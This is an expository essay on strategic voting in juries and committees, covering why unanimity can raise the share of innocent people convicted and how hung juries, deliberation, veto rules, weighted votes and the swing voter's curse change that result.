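The proof needs only one juror who sometimes votes to acquit on an i signal. Call her Dora.

Dora's vote matters only if all her colleagues have voted to convict. Since she is sometimes willing to acquit, her odds of guilt, given their yes votes and her own i signal, can be at most q/(1−q). If her signal had been g instead, the odds would have been (p/(1−p))² times as high. When the jury convicts, Dora has voted yes as well, and her yes vote can't be stronger evidence of guilt than a g signal. So the odds of guilt for a convicted defendant are at most

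q/(1−q) · (p/(1−p))²,

and turning these odds into a probability gives the floor. If there is no juror like Dora, every juror votes yes on either signal, the jury convicts everyone, and half of those convicted are innocent.

The proof does not depend on the size of the jury. Dora is willing to acquit only if the combined evidence in her colleagues' yes votes does not outweigh her single signal. That limits how much evidence those votes can contain, whether eleven people cast them or a thousand. A larger jury has more private evidence, but in equilibrium each yes vote reveals correspondingly less of it. The proof also does not depend on the assumption that jurors with the same signal behave alike, or on the prior, which is already part of Dora's odds.

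In the recurring example, the odds of guilt after a conviction under unanimity are at most 9 × 16 = 144 to 1, so at least 0.69% of those convicted are innocent. In the symmetric equilibrium the share is 2.0%, and it tends to 1 in 37, or 2.7%, as the jury grows. Under the 7-of-12 rule it is 0.40%, lower than a jury of these people could achieve under unanimity at any size. The minimum under unanimity is lower for more cautious jurors, and at q = 0.99 it is 0.06%.

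Duggan and Martinelli show that, with two equally accurate signals, the share of convicted people who are innocent is higher under unanimity than under any other rule that requires more than n/2 + 1 votes, for every jury size. This matches the table above, where the share rises from 0.12% at eight votes to 2.0% at twelve.

These results all assume that jurors share one prior probability of guilt. Ryan replaces it with a range of probabilities that jurors cannot narrow down, and has each juror choose the vote whose worst expected payoff over that range is highest. These jurors can no longer decide by asking what would be true if their vote were pivotal, because the worst case may differ between the two votes. Some prefer to randomise, since this can protect them against both possibilities, and jurors with either signal may do so in the same equilibrium. Under unanimity, the chance of convicting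 an innocent defendant still stays above a fixed positive number at every jury size, unless everyone always votes to acquit.

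## Does the case against unanimity survive richer evidence, retrials and discussion?

In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, each juror receives one of two signals, the jury always reaches a verdict, and jurors never talk to each other. Real jurors can have any degree of doubt, talk before voting, and sometimes fail to agree. Most of the case against unanimity survives when jurors receive finer evidence, but the case is much weaker if they can fail to agree or can talk. However, talking creates a new problem when jurors differ in how much doubt they will accept.

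### Evidence in degrees

Duggan and Martinelli let each juror's signal be a number s, where a higher number is at least as strong a sign of guilt as a lower one. A juror votes to convict if her number exceeds a cutoff. The yes-rates x_G and x_I are then the chances that a number exceeds the cutoff in each state. Write f_G(s) and f_I(s) for the densities of the number when the defendant is guilty or innocent. A juror whose number falls exactly on the cutoff must be indifferent when she is pivotal, so with prior π

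(x_G/x_I)^(k−1) · ((1−x_G)/(1−x_I))^(n−k) · f_G(s)/f_I(s) · π/(1−π) = q/(1−q).

This is the indifference condition of the two-signal model, with the strength of the cutoff signal in place of an i signal. No factor falls as the cutoff rises, so only one cutoff solves the equation. Raising k replaces a no vote with a yes vote among the other jurors' votes, so the left side grows and the cutoff must fall. Jurors therefore convict on weaker evidence when conviction requires more votes, as in the two-signal model.

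Duggan and Martinelli's example uses exponential distributions, which often describe waiting times. Suppose the average number is four times as high for guilty defendants as for innocent ones, the prior odds are even and q = 0.9. Solving the equation for twelve jurors gives these results.

| Votes needed to convict | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted | Innocent share of those convicted |
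|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.59% | 15% | 0.7% |
| 9 | 0.83% | 26% | 1.1% |
| 11 | 1.01% | 49% | 2.0% |
| 12 | 0.84% | 70% | 2.7% |

The results under unanimity would be the same for a jury of any size. The cutoff is inversely proportional to n, so each of twelve jurors uses a cutoff one-twelfth as high as that of a juror deciding alone, and together they convict exactly as often as that juror would. The two-signal model with 80% accurate signals also approaches the same 0.84% and 70% as a unanimous jury grows.

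Duggan and Martinelli say in their introduction that their theorem shows unanimity makes convicting an innocent defendant more likely. The theorem is actually about the share of convicted people who are innocent, shown in the last column. That share can rise even when an innocent defendant is less likely to be convicted. In the table, a unanimous jury convicts slightly fewer innocent defendants than an 11-of-12 jury, but it convicts so few guilty ones that a larger share of its convictions are wrong.

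Their condition for this bias uses the hazard rate at s, which is the density at s divided by the chance of a number above s. Let H be the hazard rate for innocent defendants divided by the rate for guilty ones. H equals x_G/x_I divided by f_G(s)/f_I(s), so it measures how much stronger an average vote to convict is than the evidence of a juror at the cutoff. Under unanimity, the odds of guilt are q/(1−q) when a juror at the cutoff is pivotal. A conviction replaces her borderline evidence with an average vote to convict, so the odds of guilt after a conviction are H · q/(1−q). Under any other rule, the odds are higher than this formula gives, because some convictions have more votes than the rule requires. Unanimous convictions are therefore the least reliable whenever H is no higher at unanimity's cutoff than at the cutoffs of the other rules. In the exponential example, H is 4 everywhere,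 and the odds of guilt after a unanimous conviction are 36 to 1.

The result for large juries also carries over. If H stays between two fixed positive bounds, both kinds of error vanish as the jury grows under every rule that requires a fixed share of the votes below 100%, but not under unanimity. H stays within such bounds if no evidence is arbitrarily conclusive. Otherwise, both errors can vanish under unanimity too. Suppose innocent defendants sometimes produce evidence that guilty ones almost never could, such as a nearly unbreakable alibi, and this evidence can be arbitrarily strong. As a unanimous jury grows, its cutoff falls until jurors vote to acquit only on such near-proof of innocence. H then grows without limit, and both errors vanish.

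Andrew Ellis showed in 2016 that the jurors in Ryan's model, who judge each vote by its worst case over a range of priors, can also do badly under majority rule. If the range is so wide that a fifty-fifty chance of innocence lies well inside it after either signal, they vote for the wrong verdict at least as often as for the right one in every equilibrium. If the ranges after the two signals do not overlap, Condorcet's conclusion holds.

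Under unanimity, such jurors may hedge. In one of Ryan's equilibria, every juror votes to convict with the same probability on either signal, and the jury convicts with probability 1−q whether or not the defendant is guilty. At q = 0.9, the jury convicts 10% of defendants. The expected loss is then 0.09 in both states, so it does not depend on a juror's belief about guilt. With 80% accurate signals, this equilibrium requires a very wide range of priors on guilt, from 69% or less to 97% or more.

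### Trials that end without a verdict

According to Povilonis (2026), 49 US states require a unanimous jury in serious criminal cases both to convict and to acquit. If the jurors remain divided, the result is a hung jury and a mistrial, after which the prosecution may try the defendant again. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) added this possibility to the model and showed that, under fairly general conditions, it is then an equilibrium for jurors to vote on their own impressions of the evidence.

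When a jury can end in a mistrial, a juror's vote decides between conviction and a mistrial if the other eleven all vote to convict, and between acquittal and a mistrial if they all vote to acquit. In the original model, her vote was pivotal under unanimity only when the other eleven all voted to convict, which was overwhelming evidence of guilt.

Suppose that in the recurring example the other eleven jurors vote on their signals, and that a mistrial brings a loss of m_G if the defendant is guilty and m_I if he is innocent. A juror with an i signal puts the probability of innocence at 0.8. The chance that he is innocent and all the others vote to acquit is 0.8 × 0.8¹¹, or 0.069, and her vote to convict would then turn a correct acquittal into a mistrial, with a loss of m_I. The chance that he is guilty and all the others vote to convict is 0.2 × 0.8¹¹, or 0.017, and her vote to acquit would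 then turn a correct conviction into a mistrial, with a loss of m_G. The other cases in which her vote matters, where all eleven are wrong, are millions of times rarer. So she should follow her signal if m_G is less than four times m_I. By the same reasoning, a juror with a g signal should follow hers if m_I is less than four times m_G.

Informative voting is therefore an equilibrium as long as the loss from a mistrial in one state is at most four times the loss in the other. This condition does not depend on the size of the jury, and it depends on the threshold of doubt only through the two losses. If a mistrial simply means a delay and another trial, the losses are likely to be similar. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's rule corresponds to treating a hung jury as an acquittal, which is no loss if the defendant is innocent and a loss of 1−q if he is guilty. Informative voting is then not an equilibrium,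 however accurate the signals are. A mistrial may have nearly the same effect as an acquittal where prosecutors usually drop the case afterward. In the recurring example, a mistrial that always frees the defendant is a loss of 0.1 when he is guilty. A juror with an i signal then has reason to vote to convict unless she counts the ordeal of an innocent defendant as a loss of at least 0.025.

Coughlan also found that when jurors vote honestly, unanimity makes trial errors less likely than any other voting rule does. In the recurring example, about one unanimous verdict in 17 million would be wrong. But if jurors voted honestly without conferring, only 7% of trials would end in a verdict, so a case would need about 15 trials on average, which no court system could afford. Hung juries alone can explain why jurors might vote honestly under unanimity, but they don't make unanimity practical for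 juries that don't confer.

How often juries hang also depends on their size. Guerra, Luppi and Parisi (2020), in *Accuracy of Verdicts under Different Jury Sizes and Voting Rules*, consider the harm from mistrials as well as from wrong verdicts. They find that either a large jury without a unanimity requirement or a small unanimous jury can give accurate verdicts while limiting mistrials. They assume that jurors vote on their own reading of the evidence, so their comparison applies only where something like Coughlan's argument makes that rational. Scottish juries always reach a decision, so Coughlan's argument gives their members no reason to vote this way.

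### Talking before the vote

Coughlan's other change was to add a straw poll before the real vote. Each juror privately casts a nonbinding ballot, and the jury sees the totals. Economists call such messages cheap talk, because sending them doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff and nobody can verify them.

Suppose the twelve jurors in the recurring example all report their signals truthfully. They then all know how many g signals there are, and all want to convict if there are at least seven. A juror's report changes the verdict only if exactly six of the others report g, which is also when her vote would be pivotal under a 7-of-12 rule. As under that rule, she then wants an acquittal if her own signal is i and a conviction if it is g, and a truthful report brings about the verdict she wants.

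The poll therefore shifts the decision from the ballot to the discussion, where the effective threshold is seven regardless of the legal one. All twelve jurors then vote the same way. Under unanimity, a juror learns nothing new from being pivotal, because she has already heard what the others know. Under any threshold from 1 to 12, the jury does as well as a silent jury under the 7-of-12 rule. It convicts 98% of guilty defendants, compared with 34.5% for a silent jury that must be unanimous.

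This works even if jurors have different standards, as long as they agree on the verdict for every possible count of signals. In the example, a juror with q = 0.55 and one with q = 0.9 both want at least seven g signals, so they can share their signals honestly. One juror with q = 0.95, who wants eight, is enough to make the argument fail. A single yes-or-no poll reveals everything only when signals have two values. As Duggan and Martinelli observe, several polls can do the same when evidence comes in a finite number of grades, but evidence on a continuous scale is harder to convey.

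In *Deliberative Voting*, Gerardi and Yariv (2006) study jurors who may have different aims and can talk in any way. Without talk, different thresholds can lead to different outcomes, but with it, every threshold from 2 to n−1 allows the same set of equilibrium outcomes. These thresholds also allow every equilibrium outcome that is possible when either conviction or acquittal requires unanimity, and may allow others.

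The proof starts with any outcome that jurors can reach in equilibrium under one intermediate rule. Jurors use the discussion to settle on the verdict that this outcome calls for, and then all vote for it. If the rule tolerates at least one dissenter, no single juror can change the verdict by defecting, so nobody has a reason to vote differently. Jurors' incentives to report honestly in the discussion depend on how their reports affect the verdict, not on the number of votes needed. If conviction must be unanimous, a single juror can block it, so each juror must also prefer conviction once the discussion has pointed to it. This extra condition can rule out some outcomes.

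Gerardi and Yariv give an example with four jurors whose signals are 75% accurate. Two have a threshold of doubt of 0.4 and two have one of 0.6. When two votes convict and the jurors can't talk, one equilibrium has three jurors following their signals and the fourth, whose threshold is 0.6, always voting to acquit. The jury then convicts whenever at least two of the three hold g. When conviction takes three votes, the fourth juror would have to always vote to convict to produce the same verdicts. She would refuse to do so with an i signal, because when her vote was pivotal the four signals would be evenly split and guilt would be only 50% likely. If the jurors can talk, they can agree to vote unanimously with the majority of the three signals. The fourth juror goes along even with an i signal, because learning that at least two of the others hold g raises her probability of guilt to 64%,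 above her threshold.

This equivalence means that the same outcomes are possible under different rules, but a jury might still reach different outcomes under each. For example, jurors can ignore the discussion and vote as if it had not happened. The argument also allows jurors to vote for a verdict they dislike because their own vote cannot change it. Suppose nine of twelve jurors want to acquit, three want to convict, and none has any private information. Every probability of conviction from 0 to 1 can then arise in equilibrium under every intermediate rule. If jurors never vote against a verdict they are certain to prefer, the jury convicts when the threshold is three or lower and acquits when it is four or higher. Gerardi and Yariv show that the equivalence holds without such votes if some combination of the others' information could persuade each juror either way, and if her own information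 sometimes matters. They suggest that jury selection in American courts serves to exclude people who fail this test.

Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv tested the effect of discussion in a laboratory experiment published in 2011. They compared simple majority, two-thirds and unanimity rules under three mixes of preferences, ranging from common to conflicting interests, with and without free discussion. Without discussion, the rules produced significantly different results, as the theory predicts. Discussion greatly reduced these differences and improved decisions under every rule, and participants consistently revealed their private signals in their messages. This is good evidence that the lack of discussion causes much of unanimity's poor performance, at least among strangers who exchange simple facts about coloured balls.

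### Why a veto can discourage candour

Truthful discussion is harder to sustain when jurors want different verdicts on the same evidence. Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005) show why with a three-juror example in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules*. Cautious jurors want to convict only if all three signals are g, while lenient jurors want to convict if at least one signal is g.

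Suppose the law requires unanimity, and everyone knows that one juror is lenient and the other two are cautious. If the lenient juror holds i and says so, the cautious jurors will acquit whatever they hold. Her report matters only if both of them hold g, and then she wants a conviction, so she claims to hold g. Coughlan had shown that when people's differing standards are common knowledge, no voting rule can guarantee that everyone tells the truth.

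Austen-Smith and Feddersen's contribution was to make the standards private. Let each juror be cautious with probability h, known to her alone. Under majority rule, a lenient juror with an i signal now runs a risk by lying. If the other two are cautious and both hold g, a false g produces the conviction she wants. If the other two are lenient and both hold i, the same lie makes them convict a defendant against whom there is no evidence at all, and she cannot outvote them. She tells the truth if the second case is at least as likely as the first, that is, if

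(1−h)² · (p³ + (1−p)³) ≥ h² · p(1−p).

With 80% accurate signals and h = 0.5, lying would help her 4% of the time and hurt her 13% of the time, so she is honest. A cautious juror with a g signal faces the same choice in reverse. At this accuracy, both are honest when h is between about 36% and 64%. More accurate signals widen this range, because a juror can then be more confident that the others have the same signal as her own.

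Under unanimity the lying juror no longer faces this risk, because if her false g persuades two lenient colleagues to convict on no evidence, she can block the conviction by voting to acquit. With the same numbers, the lie helps her 12% of the time and never hurts her. Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove more generally that full honesty by everyone is not an equilibrium under unanimity if members might disagree about the right decision on the same evidence. Whenever full honesty is an equilibrium under unanimity, it is also one under every other threshold.

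Their result runs against the common intuition that requiring unanimity makes people share what they know. It also counts against asking members to declare their leanings before a discussion, since jurors in the example report honestly only if they don't know one another's standards. However, the theorem rules out only complete honesty. It does not compare how much members reveal when they are only partly honest, a question Austen-Smith and Feddersen leave open. It also assumes that any one member can force an acquittal. If acquittal must also be unanimous, a juror who has talked her colleagues into a conviction she does not want can only hang the jury, so lying again carries some risk.

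### A veto that leaves room for dissent

Under unanimity, a member who has mild doubts must either vote for the proposal anyway or block it. In *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016) study majority rule with veto power, which lets a member dissent without single-handedly blocking the proposal. Each member consents, dissents or vetoes, and the proposal passes if a majority consents and nobody vetoes. The United Nations Security Council uses a rule of this kind, while NATO uses unanimity.

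Which rule is best depends on the evidence. Simple majority suits cases where signals of guilt and innocence are equally accurate and the two mistakes are equally bad, but unanimity does better when one negative signal outweighs positive signals from everybody else. Suppose each juror has a 30% chance of noticing something that points to innocence if the defendant is innocent, and a 0.1% chance if he is guilty. One such observation favours innocence by 300 to 1, while the fact that the other eleven jurors noticed nothing favours guilt by only 50 to 1, so the jury should acquit if even one juror has noticed something. If conviction must be unanimous and jurors vote to acquit only when they have noticed something, a jury of twelve would convict 1.4% of innocent defendants and acquit 1.2% of guilty ones.

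The veto rule can match the better of majority and unanimity rule, whether signals are equally accurate or lopsided. Members with negative signals dissent and nobody vetoes when signals are equally accurate, while members with negative signals veto when signals are lopsided. The best equilibrium under the veto rule is never worse than under the other two rules, because members can copy anything they could do under either. The proof extends McLennan's argument about common aims. But members may not reach that equilibrium. When signals are equally accurate, the veto rule also has an equilibrium in which every negative vote is a veto and the committee does as badly as under unanimity.

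In the laboratory, groups mostly found the good one. When signals were equally accurate, groups using the veto rule did as well as those using majority rule and made about a third as many mistakes as those using unanimity. Nearly all of the improvement over unanimity came from rejecting fewer good proposals. When signals were unequally accurate, the veto rule and unanimity did about equally well, and both did much better than majority rule.

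Bouton and colleagues also tested the same rule with different wording: members vote yes, abstain or vote no, and a single no blocks the proposal. The new wording significantly affected the results, in line with their suspicion that some people pick whichever option looks like the natural way to express a negative signal. When one person can block a decision, a few such people are enough to spoil the outcome. A court that wanted to let a single juror prevent a conviction without the drawbacks of unanimity would need to make clear that an ordinary vote to acquit is not a veto.

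### When unanimity itself is suspicious

All of these models assume that jurors' votes are their own. In *When Consensus Acquits*, Dewan drops that assumption to explain a rule of the Sanhedrin, the capital court described in the Talmud. The court sat in benches of 23 or 71 judges, and if all of them voted to convict, the defendant went free.

In Dewan's model, a ruler or another powerful party has captured the bench with probability λ, and a captured bench convicts unanimously whether or not the defendant is guilty. Otherwise the judges vote on independent signals. Captured benches produce no divided votes, so a divided vote is as informative as usual. A unanimous vote to convict favours guilt by a factor of

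[(1−λ)p^n + λ] / [(1−λ)(1−p)^n + λ],

which falls towards 1 as λ rises.

Even a tiny chance of capture can make a unanimous guilty vote weaker evidence than a vote with one dissent, because the dissent shows that the judges were free to disagree. With twelve judges and 80% accurate signals, an eleven-to-one vote favours guilt by about a million to one. A unanimous vote would favour it by 17 million to one if capture were impossible, but a one in 16 million chance of capture is enough to make it weaker evidence than the eleven-to-one vote. With a 1% chance of capture, the unanimous vote favours guilt by only 7.8 to 1, so at even prior odds and q = 0.9 a court should convict on eleven votes and acquit on twelve.

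Judges who understand that a unanimous vote to convict acquits the defendant would vote differently when the count is close to unanimous. The Sanhedrin's judges voted in order, with the most junior first. If all the earlier judges have voted to convict and the last judge also believes the defendant guilty, she has to vote to acquit for him to be convicted. Her vote goes against her belief, like that of a pivotal juror in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's unanimous jury who has doubts but votes to convict. Judges who are free to vote this way can therefore still convict when they want to.

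Dewan argues that the rule also deters capture, since a ruler who forces unanimity only secures an acquittal. This depends on a fake dissent being expensive to arrange. Dewan draws on the economics of vote-buying to argue that it would be, because leaving one judge outside the majority gives a rival buyer an opening that a solid bench does not. But a ruler who controls every judge could order one of them to vote to acquit, so the rule would protect nobody from a ruler that powerful.

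## What changes when members differ in leaning, skill or aims?

Most of these models assume that jurors have equally accurate signals, the same threshold of doubt and the same chance of voting yes. Members of real committees differ in all three respects, so a k-of-n rule can make some of them decisive far more often than others, even though it counts their votes equally.

### Members who lean different ways

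Suppose member j votes yes with probability x_j, independently of the others. The formula for equal yes-rates no longer works, because some groups of k−1 yes voters are now likelier than others, but a polynomial can keep track of them. Write a factor (1−x_j + x_j·z) for each colleague, where z marks a yes vote, and multiply the factors together. Choosing one term from each factor gives one pattern of votes, and every pattern with k−1 yes votes ends up in the term with z^(k−1). So

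Pr(member i is pivotal) = the coefficient of z^(k−1) in the product of (1−x_j + x_j·z) over all j ≠ i.

In an example committee of three, Eva votes yes 90% of the time, Finn 60% and Gus 30%. Multiplying the terms for Finn and Gus gives (0.4 + 0.6z)(0.7 + 0.3z) = 0.28 + 0.54z + 0.18z², and the three coefficients are Eva's chances of being pivotal at k = 1, 2 and 3.

| Chance of being pivotal | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
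|---|---|---|---|
| Eva (yes-rate 0.9) | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Finn (yes-rate 0.6) | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| Gus (yes-rate 0.3) | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.54 |

Under unanimity, a member's vote is decisive only when all the others vote yes. The probability of that is the product of all the members' yes-rates divided by her own, so the member least inclined to vote yes is decisive most often. Gus is decisive three times as often as Eva. When a single yes is enough, a member is decisive only when all the others vote no, and Eva is decisive most often. A member's own leaning has no effect on her chance of being decisive. Gus is decisive so often under unanimity because his colleagues usually vote yes.

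For the thresholds in between, compare two members, i and j, and let P(s) be the probability that exactly s of the remaining n−2 members vote yes. Member i is pivotal if j votes yes and k−2 of the rest do, or if j votes no and k−1 of the rest do. Her chance is therefore

x_j · P(k−2) + (1−x_j) · P(k−1),

and it changes with j's yes-rate at the rate P(k−2) − P(k−1). A colleague who becomes more willing to say yes makes i decisive more often if the rest are likelier to supply k−2 yes votes than k−1, and less often if the reverse is true. Subtracting the matching expression for j gives the gap between the two members' chances, (x_j − x_i) · [P(k−2) − P(k−1)]. So the more reluctant of two members is the more powerful one when yes votes are scarce for the threshold, and the less powerful one when they are plentiful. Eva is ahead of Gus at k = 2 because Finn, the only other member, is likelier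 to vote yes than no.

Differences in leaning can also make votes decisive more often on average. Eva, Finn and Gus have an average yes-rate of 0.6. If each of them voted yes 60% of the time, each would be pivotal with probability 0.48 under majority rule, but the actual average is 0.54 because the number of yes votes varies less when members lean firmly in different directions. The effect is clearer in a larger committee. Suppose six of twelve members vote yes 90% of the time, the other six vote yes 10% of the time, and seven votes are needed. Each reluctant member is pivotal 44% of the time and each willing member 24%, compared with 23% if all twelve voted yes half the time. Uncertainty about a shared yes-rate had the opposite effect.

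### Weighing votes by skill

Some voting rules give members unequal weight on purpose. A resolution of the UN Security Council needs nine of fifteen votes, including those of all five permanent members. If nobody abstains, Napel notes, this is equivalent to giving each permanent member seven votes and each other member one, and requiring 39 votes to pass. If every member votes by tossing a fair coin, a permanent member is pivotal about 5% of the time and an elected member about 0.5%.

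Weights can also reflect how reliable members are. Suppose member j's signal is right with probability p_j in either state. Her signal then multiplies or divides the odds of guilt by p_j/(1−p_j). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so someone who could see every signal would give member j the weight

w_j = ln(p_j/(1−p_j))

and convict when the total weight of the g signals exceeds that of the i signals by at least ln(q/(1−q)) − ln(π/(1−π)). Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out these weights in 1982, and Lloyd Shapley and Bernard Grofman did so in 1984. Compared with a juror who is right 80% of the time, one who is right 99% of the time should count 3.3 times as much, and one who is right 60% of the time 0.3 times as much. For members whose accuracy depends on the state, Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich derive a weight proportional to the average of the log odds in the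 two states.

A rule that counts every vote equally can waste a lot of skill. Suppose three jurors are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, the prior odds are even, and both mistakes are equally bad. The expert's weight is 2.2 and the other two have 0.4 each, so the best verdict is always the expert's, which is right 90% of the time. A majority vote of the three is right only 79% of the time. *Optimizing Voting Order on Sequential Juries* (Alpern and Chen, 2021) gives the general condition for one juror to outweigh two others with accuracies p and q. That juror's accuracy must be at least pq/(1−p−q+2pq), or equivalently, her odds of being right must be at least the product of theirs. Against two jurors who are right 60% of the time, 69% accuracy is enough.

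Neither weaker juror can improve the verdict by changing only their own vote, because a split between the other two gives no evidence of guilt or innocence. But if one always voted to convict and the other always to acquit, their votes would cancel out and the expert would decide. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich use such an example, with an infallible expert, to show that honest voting can be rational under a rule that makes poor use of what members know.

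Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich point out that committees may use equal weights because the voting rule often exists before anyone knows who the members will be, and because secret ballots make weighting hard. With equal weights, the remaining choice is k. When members are equally skilled, honest voting is rational exactly when k is the best threshold. When their skills differ, it is still true that if honest voting is rational, no other k would do better, but the best k may give some members reason to vote against their signals.

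If the three jurors' threshold of doubt is 0.7 instead of 0.5, majority rule is still the best of the three voting thresholds when everyone votes honestly, with an expected loss of 0.104 against 0.107 under unanimity. But a pivotal weaker juror with a g signal thinks guilt is only 60% likely, so she prefers to acquit. If she always acquits, the loss falls to 0.083. The other weaker juror is then pivotal only when the expert votes to convict, and guilt is then 86% likely even if her own signal is i, so her best vote is always to convict. The expert now decides alone, and the loss falls to 0.05, the lowest possible. When both mistakes were equally bad, the weaker jurors had to change their votes together to reach this outcome, but here each has a reason to change on her own.

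Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich prove that if honest voting is best for one member, it is also best for any more competent member, so only the least competent member's incentive needs checking. This explains why the weaker jurors are the ones who depart from their signals. Suppose exactly k members hold g signals. Replacing a weaker member of that group with a stronger one makes this combination of signals more likely if the defendant is guilty and less likely if he is innocent, so the stronger member has more reason to trust her own g.

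Members cannot always be ranked by skill. In another of their examples, convicting an innocent defendant is as bad as acquitting a guilty one, and the prior probability of guilt is two-thirds. One juror recognises every guilty defendant but also suspects a third of the innocent ones. The other never suspects an innocent defendant but misses a quarter of the guilty. If conviction requires both votes, the first juror should follow her signal and the second should always vote to convict. The second juror's vote matters only when the first suspects the defendant, and guilt is then 60% likely even if the second does not.

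Voting order can partly substitute for weighting votes. Alpern and Chen study three experts who vote in turn, each for whichever state she thinks likelier after seeing the earlier votes, with the majority deciding. If each signal is either g or i, the verdict is sure to match the combined evidence, whatever the experts' abilities, only if the ablest votes second. Suppose she is right 65% of the time, the others 60%, and she votes first. If the others both receive the opposite signal, each still copies her vote because it is stronger evidence than her own signal, although their two signals together should outweigh the first. If the ablest votes last, the other two may already have formed a majority. If she votes second and disagrees with the first expert, the third can infer both their signals and breaks the tie using all three.

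Alpern and Chen prove that when evidence varies in strength, the best order for three jurors voting in turn is the one of middle ability first, then the ablest, then the weakest. Voting in turn beats a simultaneous ballot only if abilities differ enough, because among similar jurors the harm from copying earlier votes outweighs the benefit of the extra information.

### Members who want different things

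Jurors can also differ in how likely guilt must be before they will convict. In the recurring example at k = 7, honest voting suits any juror whose threshold is between 50% and 94%, so moderate disagreement changes nothing. But suppose one of the twelve, Hugo, convicts whenever he thinks guilt is more than 40% likely. If he is pivotal and holds an i signal, the twelve signals split six to six, so guilt is 50% likely and he votes to convict. He therefore convicts on either signal, and the others learn nothing from his vote.

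The other eleven now face a 6-of-11 rule. A pivotal juror with a g signal knows of six g signals and five i signals, which makes guilt 80% likely, below her threshold of 90%. So in equilibrium the eleven acquit on about 5% of their g signals. Hugo still prefers to convict every time, because their votes to acquit are now weaker evidence of innocence.

The same reduction works for open partisans. If a members always vote yes and b always vote no, the remaining n−a−b members face a (k−a)-of-(n−a−b) rule. When one juror always acquits under a 7-of-12 rule, the other eleven can still vote honestly, because 7 of 11 is the right threshold for them. Two such jurors leave the other ten with a 7-of-10 rule, which is one vote too strict, so those ten start voting to convict on about 3% of their i signals. A known bias therefore does less harm than one might expect, as long as the other members are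 willing to vote against their own evidence.

### The swing voter's curse

Some members have no evidence of their own. In the 1994 Illinois elections, 3.1 million people voted for governor but only 2.1 million voted on a proposed state constitutional amendment, although the amendment came first on the ballot. The effort of getting to the polls can't explain the difference, since those who skipped the amendment were already in the booth. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1995) explains the difference by what an uninformed voter should infer from being pivotal.

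In their example, voters choose between the status quo and an alternative that is better only if it is cheap. Everyone is initially 90% sure that it is expensive. At least one voter knows the truth, but nobody knows how many do. Suppose all the uninformed voters act on their initial belief and vote for the status quo. An uninformed voter can then be pivotal only if somebody has voted for the alternative, and only an informed voter who knows it is cheap would do that. So she should vote for the alternative, despite her 90% belief. But if all the uninformed voters do this, each of them would rather vote for the status quo.

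Uninformed voters can avoid the swing voter's curse by abstaining. If all the other uninformed voters abstain, one more uninformed vote changes the outcome only when there is exactly one informed voter and the vote goes against that voter, producing a tie, so it can only do harm. The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder for an oil lease tends to overpay because winning means that everyone else thought the lease was worth less.

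The general model has informed and uninformed independents, who want the better candidate, and partisans on both sides, who don't care which is better. Voting costs nothing, the candidate with more votes wins, and a coin toss settles ties. Feddersen and Pesendorfer state that an uninformed independent who is indifferent between voting for one candidate and the other strictly prefers to abstain. Informed votes go only to the right candidate, so the wrong candidate is more likely to be a single vote behind, and a random extra vote is more likely to help the wrong candidate than the right one. Bahar Leventoglu discovered an error in their proof. Fey and Kim (2000) supplied a correct proof in *The Swing Voter's Curse: Comment*, and none of the other results depended on the mistake.

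If partisans are unevenly split, some of the uninformed independents should vote after all. In a large electorate, just enough of them vote for the candidate with fewer partisans to cancel the other's advantage, and the rest abstain, which leaves the decision to the informed independents. Feddersen and Pesendorfer give an example in which 36% of voters are committed to one side, 28% are committed to the other and 36% are independent. If a tenth of the independents are informed, about a quarter of the uninformed ones vote for the side with fewer partisans. Turnout among independents is then about a third, and the margin of victory is about 5%. If there are too few uninformed independents to close the gap, they all vote for the side with fewer partisans, even if they think its candidate is probably worse.

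In this account, turnout need not follow the chance of being decisive. When more independents are informed, more people vote, even though the margin widens and a single vote decides less often. Doubling the electorate makes each vote less likely to decide but leaves the share of abstainers about the same. Meir and Ghalme instead study voters who stay home when the cost of voting exceeds how much they believe their vote matters. If that belief shrinks with the true chance of being decisive, only people with no voting cost vote in a very large electorate. Substantial turnout can survive if voters feel influential whenever the race looks close, regardless of how many others vote. The result is then nearly tied, and in some cases either side is equally likely to win, however large the electorate.

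Even members with some information can suffer from the swing voter's curse. In *Aggregating Information by Voting*, expertise varies continuously across citizens, and each has enough evidence to lean one way or the other, yet many ignore their own signals and abstain. The assumption of common aims matters more. Kim and Fey (2005) let some voters want the opposite of what others want in each state. They find that one type can suffer from the curse and that the candidate a minority prefers can almost surely win in one state.

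In a k-of-n committee with a fixed k, abstaining has the same effect as voting no. Under a 2-of-3 rule, two uninformed members who want to leave the decision to the third must therefore cancel each other out, one voting yes and the other no, like the two weaker jurors above. If the rule were a majority of the votes cast, both could abstain instead.

### Jars, balls and students

In field data, the swing voter's curse is hard to distinguish from a simpler explanation, that people vote more when they feel sure of their opinion. David Lassen found that residents of four of Copenhagen's fifteen districts, who had received detailed information about the choices in a referendum, were more likely to vote, as both explanations predict. Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2005), in *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory*, therefore designed an experiment in which the two explanations predict different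 behaviour.

The 56 participants, all Princeton students, voted in groups of seven for 30 rounds, with new groups each round. A computer assigned each group one of two jars. Both held six white balls, but jar 1 also held two red balls and jar 2 two yellow ones. Each student privately drew one ball, so a quarter of the draws revealed the jar for certain and the rest revealed nothing. Students then voted for one of the jars or abstained. Everyone in the group earned 80 cents if the majority was right and 5 cents if it was wrong, whether or not they voted. In some rounds the computer added two or four votes for jar 1 to represent partisans, and in half the sessions jar 1 had a 5/9 chance of being the group's jar.

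Students drew a coloured ball 422 times and voted for the right jar every time. When they drew a white ball, they behaved as follows.

| Chance of jar 1 | Computer votes for jar 1 | Predicted to vote for jar 2 | Voted for jar 2 | Voted for jar 1 | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 0% | 8% | 0.5% | 91% |
| 1/2 | 2 | 36% | 43% | 6% | 51% |
| 1/2 | 4 | 76% | 77% | 4% | 19% |
| 5/9 | 0 | 0% | 7% | 20% | 73% |
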